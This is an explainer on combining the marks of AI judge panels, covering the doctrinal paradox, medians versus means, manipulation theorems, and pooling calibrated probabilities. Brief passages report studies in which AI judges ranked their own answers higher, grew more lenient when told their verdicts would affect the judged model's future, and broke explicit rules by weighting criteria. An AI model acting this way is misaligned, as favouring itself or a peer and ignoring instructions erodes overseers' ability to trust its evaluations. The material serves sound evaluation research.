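| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Good answers it fails | 28% | 48% |
| Bad answers it passes | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The conclusion-based procedure becomes more accurate than the premise-based one if fewer than about 42% of answers meet each criterion. It is also more accurate at the original prior if the judges are weak. With p = 0.6, it is right 86% of the time, against 82% for the premise-based procedure. That is little reason to prefer it, however, because a system that failed every answer without reading it would be right 87.5% of the time.

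In *The doctrinal paradox*, the mathematicians Alabert and Farré compared the procedures by their rates of false positives and false negatives. They found the premise-based rule the best of three for all values of their model's parameters. One of the three was a new rule that falls roughly between the other two. This result doesn't contradict Bovens and Rabinowicz, because Alabert and Farré weight the two error rates equally, whereas overall accuracy gives false passes more weight when most answers are bad. An overseer for whom releasing one bad answer is as bad as losing fifty good ones has a reason to count conclusions even if good answers are common.

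Bovens and Rabinowicz report Philip Pettit's view that a group's reasons matter even when its verdict is right. He holds that a group should have collective knowledge, meaning a true belief supported by the right reasons, and that published reasons let citizens contest a decision. They also give the reply that, on one account of knowledge, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable method produced it, and the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes the more reliable method. For an AI panel, the importance of the reasons depends partly on how the panel is used. A developer who uses the panel's marks to repair an answer needs the marks to be right, while someone who only wants to block bad answers may not.

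*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005) extends the analysis to any number of criteria, k. Suppose an answer meets all of them and each judge's competence lies between one half and the k-th root of one half. As the panel grows, the probability approaches 1 that the panel passes the answer on every criterion while a majority of judges reject it. For three criteria the upper limit is again 0.794, because a judge with lower competence recognises a good answer less than half the time. With 101 judges and p = 0.7, the two procedures would disagree on more than 99% of good answers.

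When a very large panel of independent, moderately competent judges passes an answer by majority on every criterion but rejects it by majority overall, the disagreement is strong evidence that the answer is good. If the answer fails even one criterion, the probability of such a disagreement approaches zero as the panel grows.

No one uses a panel of 101 AI judges for a tax question, but electorates are large, and List cites a study of one by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker. They examined three environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot. Voters accepted two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of the sampled electorate had chosen that combination.

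### How competent AI judges are on single criteria

Whether real judges reach 0.794 depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 pairs, each made up of one criterion and one piece of AI work, and compared the models' marks with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. On research reports, 17 of the 18 models scored above 85%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%. On records of coding agents' work, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and half of the models fell below 79.4%. If three independent judges were each as accurate as GPT-5.4 was on the coding records, a pass like the one in the tax example would have a 0.71 probability of being true. With three judges as accurate as the 9-billion-parameter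 Qwen3.5, which scored 71.6%, the probability would be 0.37.

Whether judges are strict or lenient can matter more than their balanced accuracy. A strict judge who passes 70% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%, as does a lenient judge who passes 90% and 30%. If three criteria each pass by two votes to one, and each had a prior probability of 1/2 of being met, the probability that the answer meets all three is 0.84 with three strict judges and 0.18 with three lenient ones. The probability is lower with lenient judges because they rarely fail a met criterion, so a dissenting vote is stronger evidence that the criterion is unmet.

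Peng and colleagues found both strict and permissive judging, and the same model's tendency could change with the kind of work. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive. An overseer therefore needs each judge's two error rates, measured on the kind of work being judged.

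Competence also varies from one criterion to the next. When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on a sample of the coding criteria, it was usually right on 80.2% of them. On the other 19.8% it was usually wrong, and taking the majority of the nine runs lowered accuracy from 10.5% for a single run to zero.

Divided votes probably come disproportionately from hard criteria. Suppose that half of all criteria are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but hard criteria produce nearly five times as many two-to-one votes as easy ones. A criterion that passes by two to one is then met with probability 0.70 instead of 0.80, and all three are met with probability 0.35, so the panel's pass is now more likely to be wrong than right. An overseer who puts a judge's average accuracy into the p³ formula will tend to trust contested passes too much. Unanimous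 marks are also weaker evidence than they would be from independent judges, because AI judges make many of the same mistakes. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### One criterion per call or several

A system can send a judge one criterion at a time or several together, which is cheaper. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods with six models on a fifth of their benchmark. For research reports the effect of batching was small and mixed, ranging from a loss of 6.5 points of balanced accuracy to a gain of 2.3. For coding records it was often severe. These are the changes for three of the models, compared with one criterion per call:

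| Criteria per call | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| 3 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| 4 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| 5 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

All six models lost accuracy when a single call covered four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full set of coding records. With three independent judges of that accuracy, the contested pass would have a 0.53 probability of being correct. If batching three criteria lowered the score by 19.3 points, the panel would still report a pass, but the probability would fall to 0.23.

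The length of the material seems to explain much of the difference. The coding records averaged 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the research reports 7,100. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three inexpensive models 5,003 marks to make, first one criterion at a time and then with each item's whole rubric in a single request. The change had little overall effect on material such as essays, chat replies and short dialogues.

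Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed accuracy within five points, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a clear difference. Using the whole rubric raised accuracy on essays by English learners by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lowered accuracy by about five points in the other two, which involved different tasks. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so they are a fairly cheap precaution for long material.

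Both studies had AI judges mark every criterion separately, even in batched calls, so they don't show whether a judge assesses a whole answer better than its own marks would imply. In the model with p = 0.8, a judge who derives the verdict from the marks recognises only 51% of good answers. The case for counting conclusions would be much stronger if the same judge, when asked directly whether an answer is good enough, recognised 80% of good answers and still rejected just as many bad ones. An overseer can test this on answers that experts have already graded.

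### Linked criteria and objections outside the rubric

A careful writer tends to achieve accuracy, completeness and clarity together, but the p³ formula treats them as unrelated. In the extreme case, an answer meets either every criterion or none. The nine marks in the tax example are then nine votes on whether the answer is good, with six in favour and three against. With p = 0.8 and even odds beforehand, the answer is good with probability 0.98. Even if only one answer in eight is good, as in the original model, the probability is 0.90.

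Meeting one criterion can also make it harder to meet another. An answer that covers every exception in the tax code may be hard to read, and if few answers are both complete and clear, the probability is lower than p³.

Careful drafting of the rubric doesn't remove these links. Patel and colleagues wrote their rubric items so that the score on one doesn't depend on the others. This helps keep a judge from counting the same fault twice, but answers that meet one item may still be more likely to meet another.

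A judge's marks on unrelated criteria can be correlated when a general impression colours each rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve AI judges of essays and found an average residual correlation of 0.26, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. Such figures depend heavily on the statistical calibration. Figures for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

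A strong halo makes the pattern in the tax example rarer, since a judge who dislikes an answer will mark it down on several criteria at once. List notes that if each judge is either right on all the criteria or wrong on all of them, the two procedures always agree. With a weaker halo the pattern can still occur, but the overseer can't multiply the three probabilities, because that assumes each judge assessed the criteria separately.

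The remaining assumption is that a judge's overall verdict depends only on its marks. This may be false when the overseer asks the judges for that verdict directly. For example, all three models might reject the tax answer because it recommends something illegal, even though no criterion mentions legality.

Rubrics also leave room for judgment when they don't specify how to weigh one criterion against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which response A beats response B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting of the criteria and loses by the same margin under another. Both weightings fit the rubric, so a judge who picks a winner adds a value judgment, usually without saying so. In a test on human scores, an explicit trade-off rule settled pairs that the criteria alone left open. The results for those pairs disagreed with the target verdicts 3.9% of the time, compared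 with 0.9% for pairs that needed no trade-off.

How much the overseer should trust the verdict depends heavily on whether the three rejections are new evidence. If they merely follow from the marks, the probability that the verdict is true stays at 51%. If instead each judge assesses the answer afresh, is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the marks, the three rejections multiply the odds by (0.3/0.7)³, and the probability drops to about 8%. A model that has just filled in a rubric will probably fall somewhere between these cases, because its overall verdict will draw on many of the same impressions. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise the opposite worry about human committees, whose members may ignore a prescribed criterion or add private ones. Voting on the premises at least keeps a private criterion from deciding the result openly, though a judge determined to reject an answer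 can still mark the answer down on a criterion it meets.

An overseer can avoid most of these assumptions by having experts check a sample of the answers that the panel passed but every judge's marks failed. The share that the experts approve directly estimates the probability. If they check 100 such answers and approve about half, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. At the rate in the original model, however, the panel would have to grade about 33,000 answers to produce those 100.

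## Averaged and median scores

If three judges score an answer 2, 2 and 8 out of 10, the mean is 4, a score that none of them gave. Three scores of 4 have the same mean, so an overseer who sees only the mean can't tell whether all three judges found the answer mediocre or two found it bad and one found it good.

If three judges give scores of 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2. When an odd number of judges score a single question, the median is always some judge's score, because it is the middle entry in the ordered list. Dietrich and List note that it is also the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. The mean, 4, doesn't meet this condition because two of the three judges consider it too high.

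The two rules also define a compromise differently. The median minimises the total distance to the judges' scores, which is 6 from the median of 2 and 8 from the mean of 4. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which is 36 from the median and 24 from the mean. Squaring gives extra weight to large disagreements, so the single score of 8 pulls the mean upwards.

When a panel has an even number of judges, the two middle scores may differ, and the designer has to choose the lower one, the upper one or a point between them, which may be a score no judge gave. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of four judges was not unique for 7.4% to 22.9% of marks, depending on the dataset.

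### Medians that contradict one another

When questions are linked, the medians may together match no judge. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), its employment and its GDP, which must equal productivity times employment:

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
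| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's row is consistent, but the row of medians is not, because 106 times 26 is 2,756, which differs from the third median. The first two medians come from Expert 3 and the third from Expert 1, so no expert gave all three.

The means have the same problem. Multiplying 103 by 30 gives 3,090, which is 74 more than the mean GDP, and none of the three means matches any expert's estimate. The gap arises because the experts who gave high estimates for productivity gave low ones for employment. The mean of the products equals the product of the means only if the two sets of estimates are uncorrelated across the panel.

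When each judge's total is the sum of their scores on several criteria, the mean scores always add up to the mean total, but the median scores may not add up to the median total. Suppose three judges score an essay for accuracy and clarity. The first gives it 5 and 1, the second 1 and 5, and the third 2 and 2, so their totals are 6, 6 and 4. The median scores for accuracy and clarity are both 2, which add up to 4, but the median total is 6.

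A panel can avoid the contradiction by taking medians only for productivity and employment and multiplying them, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion. This is the premise-based procedure applied to numbers, and the result again depends on which quantities the panel treats as premises. If it takes medians for employment and GDP instead, productivity comes out at 111.5 thousand euros, which no expert estimated. Sub-scores on a rubric are natural premises for a total, but Dietrich and List point out that for an economy or a climate system there may be no clear basis for choosing them.

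### Scales, strict judges and outliers

An average is meaningful only if it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The mean of 10°C and 20°C is 15°C, and converting both readings to Fahrenheit before averaging gives the same temperature, 59°F. But if two experts estimate an earthquake's magnitude at 5 and 7, the mean depends on the scale. Averaging the magnitudes gives 6. Each step in magnitude stands for ten times as much ground movement, so averaging the movement instead gives a magnitude of about 6.7. The median of a panel with an odd number of members depends only on the order of the estimates, so it is the same expert's estimate on either scale.

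Rubric scores often resemble the earthquake case because they attach numbers to words such as "poor" and "excellent". Suppose one answer gets 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale and another gets 5, 2 and 1. The first has the higher mean. If the designer makes "excellent" count as 10 instead of 5, the second does, although no judge has changed its assessment. The first answer has the higher median on both scales.

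*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat such scores as if the steps between them were equal, and that this can put results in the wrong order however much data the evaluators collect. It recommends a model from educational testing in which the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the ability of the system being graded, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the strictness of the judge, and τₖ is the difficulty of step k, which may differ from step to step.

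Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models scored 977 Portuguese-language exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. On average, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a designer who chose judges by correlation would not notice the difference in strictness. Replacing Llama with Sonnet on a panel of three would lower the panel's mean score by 73 points for the same essays.

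Taking the median would not have corrected the panel's strictness, because eleven of the twelve models were stricter than the human reference. Their average deviations have a mean of −88 points and a median of −82. Asking each model several times makes its score steadier but no more accurate. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, so most of the error came from something other than overall strictness.

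The median protects against a single extreme score. Dietrich and List recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 visitors to an English fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. One more guess of a million pounds would have roughly doubled the mean but left the median almost unchanged.

In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with three small vision models, which estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from photographs. The median did better than the mean on all three tasks, and on average it was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. The models sometimes got these open-ended numbers badly wrong. When they saw only the photograph, the median price was off by 88% on average.

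An outlier can do much less harm on a five-point scale, because one judge in three can move the mean by at most 1.33 points. If the judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the mean is more accurate than the median, which has about 35% more variance with three judges.

### Judges who exaggerate

The judge who gave the 8 in the opening example may think the answer deserves only a 4. Suppose it does, and it expects the other two judges to give a 2 each. An honest 4 would produce a mean of 2.67, while an 8 would produce a mean of 4. To bring the mean of n scores to a target t, a judge reports nt minus the sum of the other scores, or the nearest score the scale allows.

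Exaggerating a score doesn't work against a median, which is 2 whether the third judge reports 4, 8 or 10. A judge whose honest score is above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher score. Reporting a score below the median can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the judge's view.

Dietrich and List say that a judge can manipulate a question if the panel's result differs from the judge's honest answer and the judge can move it toward that answer by misreporting. By their Theorem 2, if a rule accepts every combination of consistent evaluations and no judge can ever manipulate it, it must satisfy issuewise independence (the result on a question depends only on the answers to that question) and reinforcement monotonicity (the result stays the same if a judge switches to it). Averaging violates the second condition. The two conditions don't quite guarantee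 that a rule can't be manipulated, but slightly stronger ones do, and the median meets those.

Theorem 3 follows from this and the paper's first theorem, which showed that no rule for linked questions like the GDP example can meet those two conditions and four others. Under Theorem 3, no rule for such questions that is immune to manipulation can also accept every combination of consistent evaluations, always return a consistent result, treat the judges equally and be neutral between two competing score sheets.

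In the GDP example, the experts cannot manipulate medians taken separately for each quantity, but those medians contradict one another. Calculating GDP as median productivity times median employment makes the figures consistent and gives 2,756 billion. However, Expert 1, who believes that GDP is 2,900 billion, can manipulate this result by reporting employment of 27.4 million instead of 25 million. That report becomes the median for employment and raises the panel's GDP to about 2,900 billion.

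Dietrich and List say that whether judges use such opportunities depends on what they know about the others' answers and whether they care only about the result. AI judges that score separately don't see one another's scores. But an ordinary bias can distort a mean in the same way as strategic scoring. Two studies found biases in AI judges, though neither showed deliberate exaggeration. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that three judge models generally became more lenient when told that their verdicts would affect the future of the model being judged.

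*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the median to limit how much people who label training data can steer the resulting model by misstating their preferences. Its method estimates what each labeller values and takes the median on each dimension separately. The protection is only approximate, partly because the estimates contain errors. Medians also don't protect against judges who share a bias, since two judges out of three can determine the result.

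### When larger panels make the median more accurate

Dietrich and List's Theorem 4 extends the jury theorem from yes-or-no questions to scores. It assumes that the judges err independently, given the true values, and that they all have the same probabilities of giving each possible answer. It also assumes that on every question, whatever the true score, each judge is more than 50% likely not to score too low and more than 50% likely not to score too high. For panels with an odd number of judges, the probability that the median is exactly right then never falls as the panel grows, and it approaches 1.

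Individual judges need not be right very often for their median score to usually be correct. Suppose each judge independently gives the correct score 40% of the time, a lower one 30% of the time and a higher one 30%. The median of three such judges is correct with probability 57%, and the median of eleven with probability 84%. As the medians approach the true scores on every question, contradictions between them disappear, because the true scores are consistent with each other.

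The two chances in the definition of competence add up to 1 plus the chance of an exactly correct score, so both can exceed one half only if judges sometimes get the score exactly right. That is plausible when they score on a five-point scale, but hardly plausible when they estimate a price to the cent.

Dietrich and List themselves call the assumptions "very unrealistic". The judges needn't all be equally good, since the limiting result still holds if they are competent on average. Independence and competence are harder to defend, because judges often rely on the same evidence, which can mislead them all. If the judges only tend to be competent, larger panels are still more reliable, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty.

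The theorem fails when the judges share a bias. If each judge scores too low 60% of the time, adding judges makes the median more likely to be too low. Dietrich and List cite a result by B. Kilinc (2025) that suggests taking a score far enough above or below the middle of the ordered list to offset the bias, but the designer has to know the bias first.

### Medians and means in legal consultations

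DLawBench shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. In this test a model interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo, and three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score the work by the share of requirements it meets. Zhang and colleagues compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. The table gives the differences on a scale from 0 to 1:

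| What the judges scored | Average difference | Exceeded in 5% of cases | Share of differences above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts covered | 0.037 | 0.111 | 27.3% |
| Questions asked of the client | 0.061 | 0.167 | 50.3% |
| Facts handled correctly | 0.035 | 0.100 | 25.9% |
| Legal issues addressed | 0.066 | 0.222 | 51.3% |
| Claims with support | 0.037 | 0.091 | 28.7% |

The mean and median differed most where the judges needed the most professional judgment about the particular case. The largest difference was 0.333 on four of the five measures, which happens when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median partly because the mean of such scores matches no judge's verdict.

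Differences of this size could matter in a ranking where the top two models were only 0.016 apart on legal reasoning. But the table doesn't show the direction of each difference, and over many consultations the positive and negative differences may largely cancel out.

A small difference between the mean and the median does not mean that the judges agreed. With three scores, that difference is one third of the gap between the highest and middle scores minus one third of the gap between the middle and lowest. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are far apart but evenly spaced, so their mean and median are both 0.5.

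Zhang and colleagues describe the median as equivalent to a majority vote for continuous scores, but a median of total scores can differ from the result of a majority vote on each criterion. In the tax example, every model passes two of the three criteria, so the median score is 0.67, but a majority vote on each criterion gives the answer a perfect 1.

### Unstated weights inside one judge

A judge that returns a single overall verdict has already combined several criteria, using its own weights if the rubric gives none. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this by giving six models, with reasoning turned off, the exact result of comparing two responses on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed a model to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the model had to say that the comparison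 was undecided. The instructions prohibited weighting the criteria or counting how many each response won.

All six models were right every time one response was clearly better or the two were equal. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, many of these choices changed. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, always the one that had won more criteria. The models had in effect taken a majority vote among the criteria, which the instructions forbade.

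Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Better reasoning doesn't solve the separate problem of a rubric that gives no rule. GPT-6.1 Sol read the responses themselves in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. It never named a winner under the explicit rule, but without a rule it named one 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it didn't state the trade-off it had relied on.

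Two judges may therefore agree on every criterion and still disagree on the winner. If they use the two weightings described earlier, which favour opposite responses by 0.70 to 0.30, averaging their scores gives each response 0.50, and the panel reports a tie that neither judge found. Adding judges would only bring in more unstated weights. The overseer can instead collect the judges' marks on each criterion and combine them with a published weighting.

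An explicit rule makes the value judgment visible but doesn't guarantee that the marks are right. On real pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments under the explicit rule. It followed the rule each time, but its own marks showed no conflict.

### What the spread adds

From a mean alone, the overseer can infer only that at least one judge scored at or above it and at least one at or below it. A median shows which side of the pass mark most judges are on. If the pass mark is 5, a median of 2 means that most of the judges would fail the answer, but with a mean of 4, most could have either passed or failed it.

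Reporting a measure of spread with the mean may still not show which verdict most of the judges reached. Scores of 2, 2 and 8 have the same mean, range (6) and standard deviation (2.83) as scores of 0, 6 and 6, but the first panel fails the answer by two to one and the second passes it by two to one. For a panel of three, the simplest solution is to report all the scores.

A wide spread in the judges' scores may arise because experts really disagree about the item or because the judges don't know what experts would say. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates these two causes because collecting more expert labels reduces only the second. An overseer who sends the items with the widest spread to experts will spend some of the experts' time on questions they can't settle.

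The spread of marks among AI judges does not necessarily match the spread among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and AI marks on Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested answers, one examiner gave low marks and two gave high marks, but the AI judges did not divide the same way. An overseer who saw only the AI marks could therefore misjudge how the examiners split.

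A single judge's score can also hide uncertainty. Two judges may both report a 3, even though one gives it a 95% probability and the other considers a 4 almost as likely as a 3. *JudgeMoE* (2026) keeps each judge's probabilities for every possible score and pools them before reducing the result to one number, so near-ties like the second judge's still affect the final score.

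## Pooled probabilities and calibration

Suppose two AI judges each give a claim a 0.7 probability of being true. Half of the claims they judge are true, the judges have independent evidence, and both are calibrated. Their average is 0.7, but the probability that the claim is true given both reports is about 0.845.

To see why, suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are true, and that two calibrated judges each put every claim at either 0.7 or 0.3. Each judge then gives 0.7 to 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. If the judges err independently, both give 0.7 to 245 of the true claims (0.7 × 0.7 × 500) and 45 of the false ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 500). So 245 of the 290 claims that both put at 0.7 are true, or 84.5%.

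Neither judge reported 0.845, but it is the probability that either should reach after seeing the other's evidence as well as its own.

### Linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools

The linear pool is a weighted average of the judges' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic and multiplicative pools are easier to write with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7/3. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' odds, again with weights that add up to 1:

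o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The multiplicative pool multiplies the odds without any weights:

o = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

For two judges, this amounts to a probability of

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

The table compares the pools for four pairs of reports, with equal weights in the linear and logarithmic pools:

| Reports | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 |
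| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

Only the multiplicative pool can return a probability outside the range of the judges' reports. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls this synergy. The last row of the table shows an example from that paper, taken from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a dose, after allowing for a possible calculation error, and a colleague who works it out separately is 96% confident. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has confirmed the dose.

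Bayes' rule justifies multiplying the judges' odds if half of all claims are true, each judge is calibrated, and the judges' reports are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Each report of q then multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), because the claims that a calibrated judge puts at q are true with frequency q. A report of 0.5 therefore leaves the odds unchanged, whereas averaging it in pulls the pooled probability towards 0.5.

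The multiplicative pool also counts votes as the jury theorem does. If every judge reports either 0.8 or 0.2, opposite reports cancel, so only the difference between the two camps matters. Easwaran and colleagues point out that ten unanimous judges then provide exactly as much evidence as 1,010 judges against 1,000. The pooled probability is about 0.999999 in both cases, while the average is 0.8 for the ten judges and barely above 0.5 for the 2,010. People tend to find this hard to accept, and with a real panel their doubt would be reasonable. Independent judges who were right 80% of the time would almost never split so evenly, so the split would be a good reason to doubt that the judges were independent or that accurate.

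A different justification for the linear pool comes from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026), which shows that it is the forecast closest on average to the judges' own when distance is measured with the Brier score or a related score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily, the closest forecast is the logarithmic pool. Either pool can therefore be justified as a representation of what the judges think, which is a different aim from finding the probability that the claim is true.

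### Base rates and success rates

The figure of 0.845 depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true. If 90% of claims are true and both judges know it, a judge who reports 0.7 has found evidence against the claim. When two judges find such evidence independently, the claim is less likely to be true than either reports.

To avoid counting the base rate more than once, the overseer multiplies the judges' odds and divides by the base-rate odds once for every judge after the first. With two reports of 0.7, this gives:

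| Share of claims that are true | Probability after two reports of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |

In the last row, both judges think the claim is probably true, but the correct conclusion from their reports is that it is probably false. Easwaran and colleagues give a milder example. Three friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny, each put the chance of sun on Saturday at 0.8. None of them has learned anything about Saturday, so the pooled probability should stay at 0.8, but multiplying the odds without the correction would give 0.98.

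The multiplicative pool can also mislead an overseer who wants to know how often something happens. If two judges each estimate that an agent completes 70% of its tasks, their agreement is no reason to think that it completes 84.5%. The pool should instead multiply the probabilities the judges assign to each possible success rate. Suppose both judges start out regarding all rates as equally likely, and each then sees seven successes in a different set of ten attempts. The pooled opinion is the same as that of a single judge who started out the same way and saw 14 successes in 20 attempts. The most likely rate is still 70%, but the pooled probabilities are more concentrated around it. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit this result to a 2010 paper by Franz Dietrich and describe the rule as effectively adding the other person's evidence to your own.

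### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are not calibrated

In the opening example, the average is 0.7 for 290 claims, of which 84.5% are true, and 0.3 for another 290, of which 15.5% are true. The judges disagree on the other 420, where the average is 0.5 and half of the claims are true. The average is underconfident because, when it is 0.7 or 0.3, it is closer to 0.5 than the actual share of true claims is.

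Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that if two different forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, are both calibrated, no weighted average of them is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the same for probabilities of events and any number of forecasters. They also found that the average lacks sharpness, meaning it stays closer to the base rate than the forecasters' information justifies.

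The reason is fairly simple for two judges with equal weights. Each claim has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. When a calibrated judge gives claims a probability of p, a share p of them are true, so the judge's reports multiplied by the claims' values have the same mean as the squares of the reports. In the example both means are 0.29. These two means would also be equal for a calibrated average. The average multiplied by the claims' values does have a mean of 0.29, halfway between the two judges' means. But its square has a mean of only 0.273, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the two reports differ. The average therefore varies too little to match the outcomes.

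Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended these results to other kinds of forecast and showed that if each forecaster gives ranges of the right width for a quantity, the linear pool's ranges tend to be too wide. In Krüger's version, the pool is also more underconfident the more the forecasters disagree.

A poorly calibrated average can still be useful. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes Robert Clemen, who in a 1989 review called the evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy "virtually unanimous". In the opening example, a single judge has a Brier score of 0.210 and the average has 0.193. The improvement equals the mean squared distance between the judges' reports and their average, which is why Krüger treats disagreement as a measure of what a panel gains by averaging. The multiplicative pool scores better still, at 0.181.

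Averaging also partly corrects for judges' overconfidence, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain its success. Suppose the two judges have the same evidence as before but exaggerate it, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.3. When one judge reports 0.9, the claim is true 70% of the time, so that judge is 20 points too high. When both report 0.9, the claim is true 84.5% of the time, so their average of 0.9 is only 5.5 points too high. The multiplicative pool gives 0.99, which is 14 points too high. If the judges exaggerated only to 0.845, the average would be perfectly calibrated.

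### Corrections and shared evidence

A designer can correct an underconfident average by pushing it away from one half. Ranjan and Gneiting do this with a beta transformation, which passes the average through an S-shaped curve. The designer fits the curve's two parameters to past outcomes. If both parameters are 3, the curve turns 0.7 into 0.84 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

Another correction raises the logarithmic pool's odds to a power that the designer fits. According to a comment on the forum page *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää and colleagues tested this method on real forecasts and found that it had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed average, even though the data did not meet the method's statistical assumptions.

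For two judges, both the logarithmic and the multiplicative pool are special cases of one formula:

log o = w (log o₁ + log o₂)

The discount w is 1 in the multiplicative pool and 1/2 in the logarithmic pool with equal weights. Which value is right depends on how much evidence the judges share. Suppose the second judge sometimes looks at the same evidence as the first and copies its report, and otherwise relies on independent evidence. Both judges remain calibrated in every row of this table:

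| How often the second judge copies | Share of claims true when both report 0.7 | Correct discount w |
|---|---|---|
| never | 84.5% | 1 |
| a quarter of the time | 79.2% | 0.79 |
| half of the time | 75.3% | 0.66 |
| three quarters of the time | 72.3% | 0.57 |
| always | 70.0% | 0.50 |

A correction fitted to judges with independent evidence will overshoot when an overseer uses it on judges who share evidence. In the bottom row, any change from 0.7 makes the result worse. A correction that pushes probabilities away from one half can even go in the wrong direction if the base rate is far from one half. With a base rate of 0.9 and independent evidence, it would raise 0.7 when the correct probability is 0.38.

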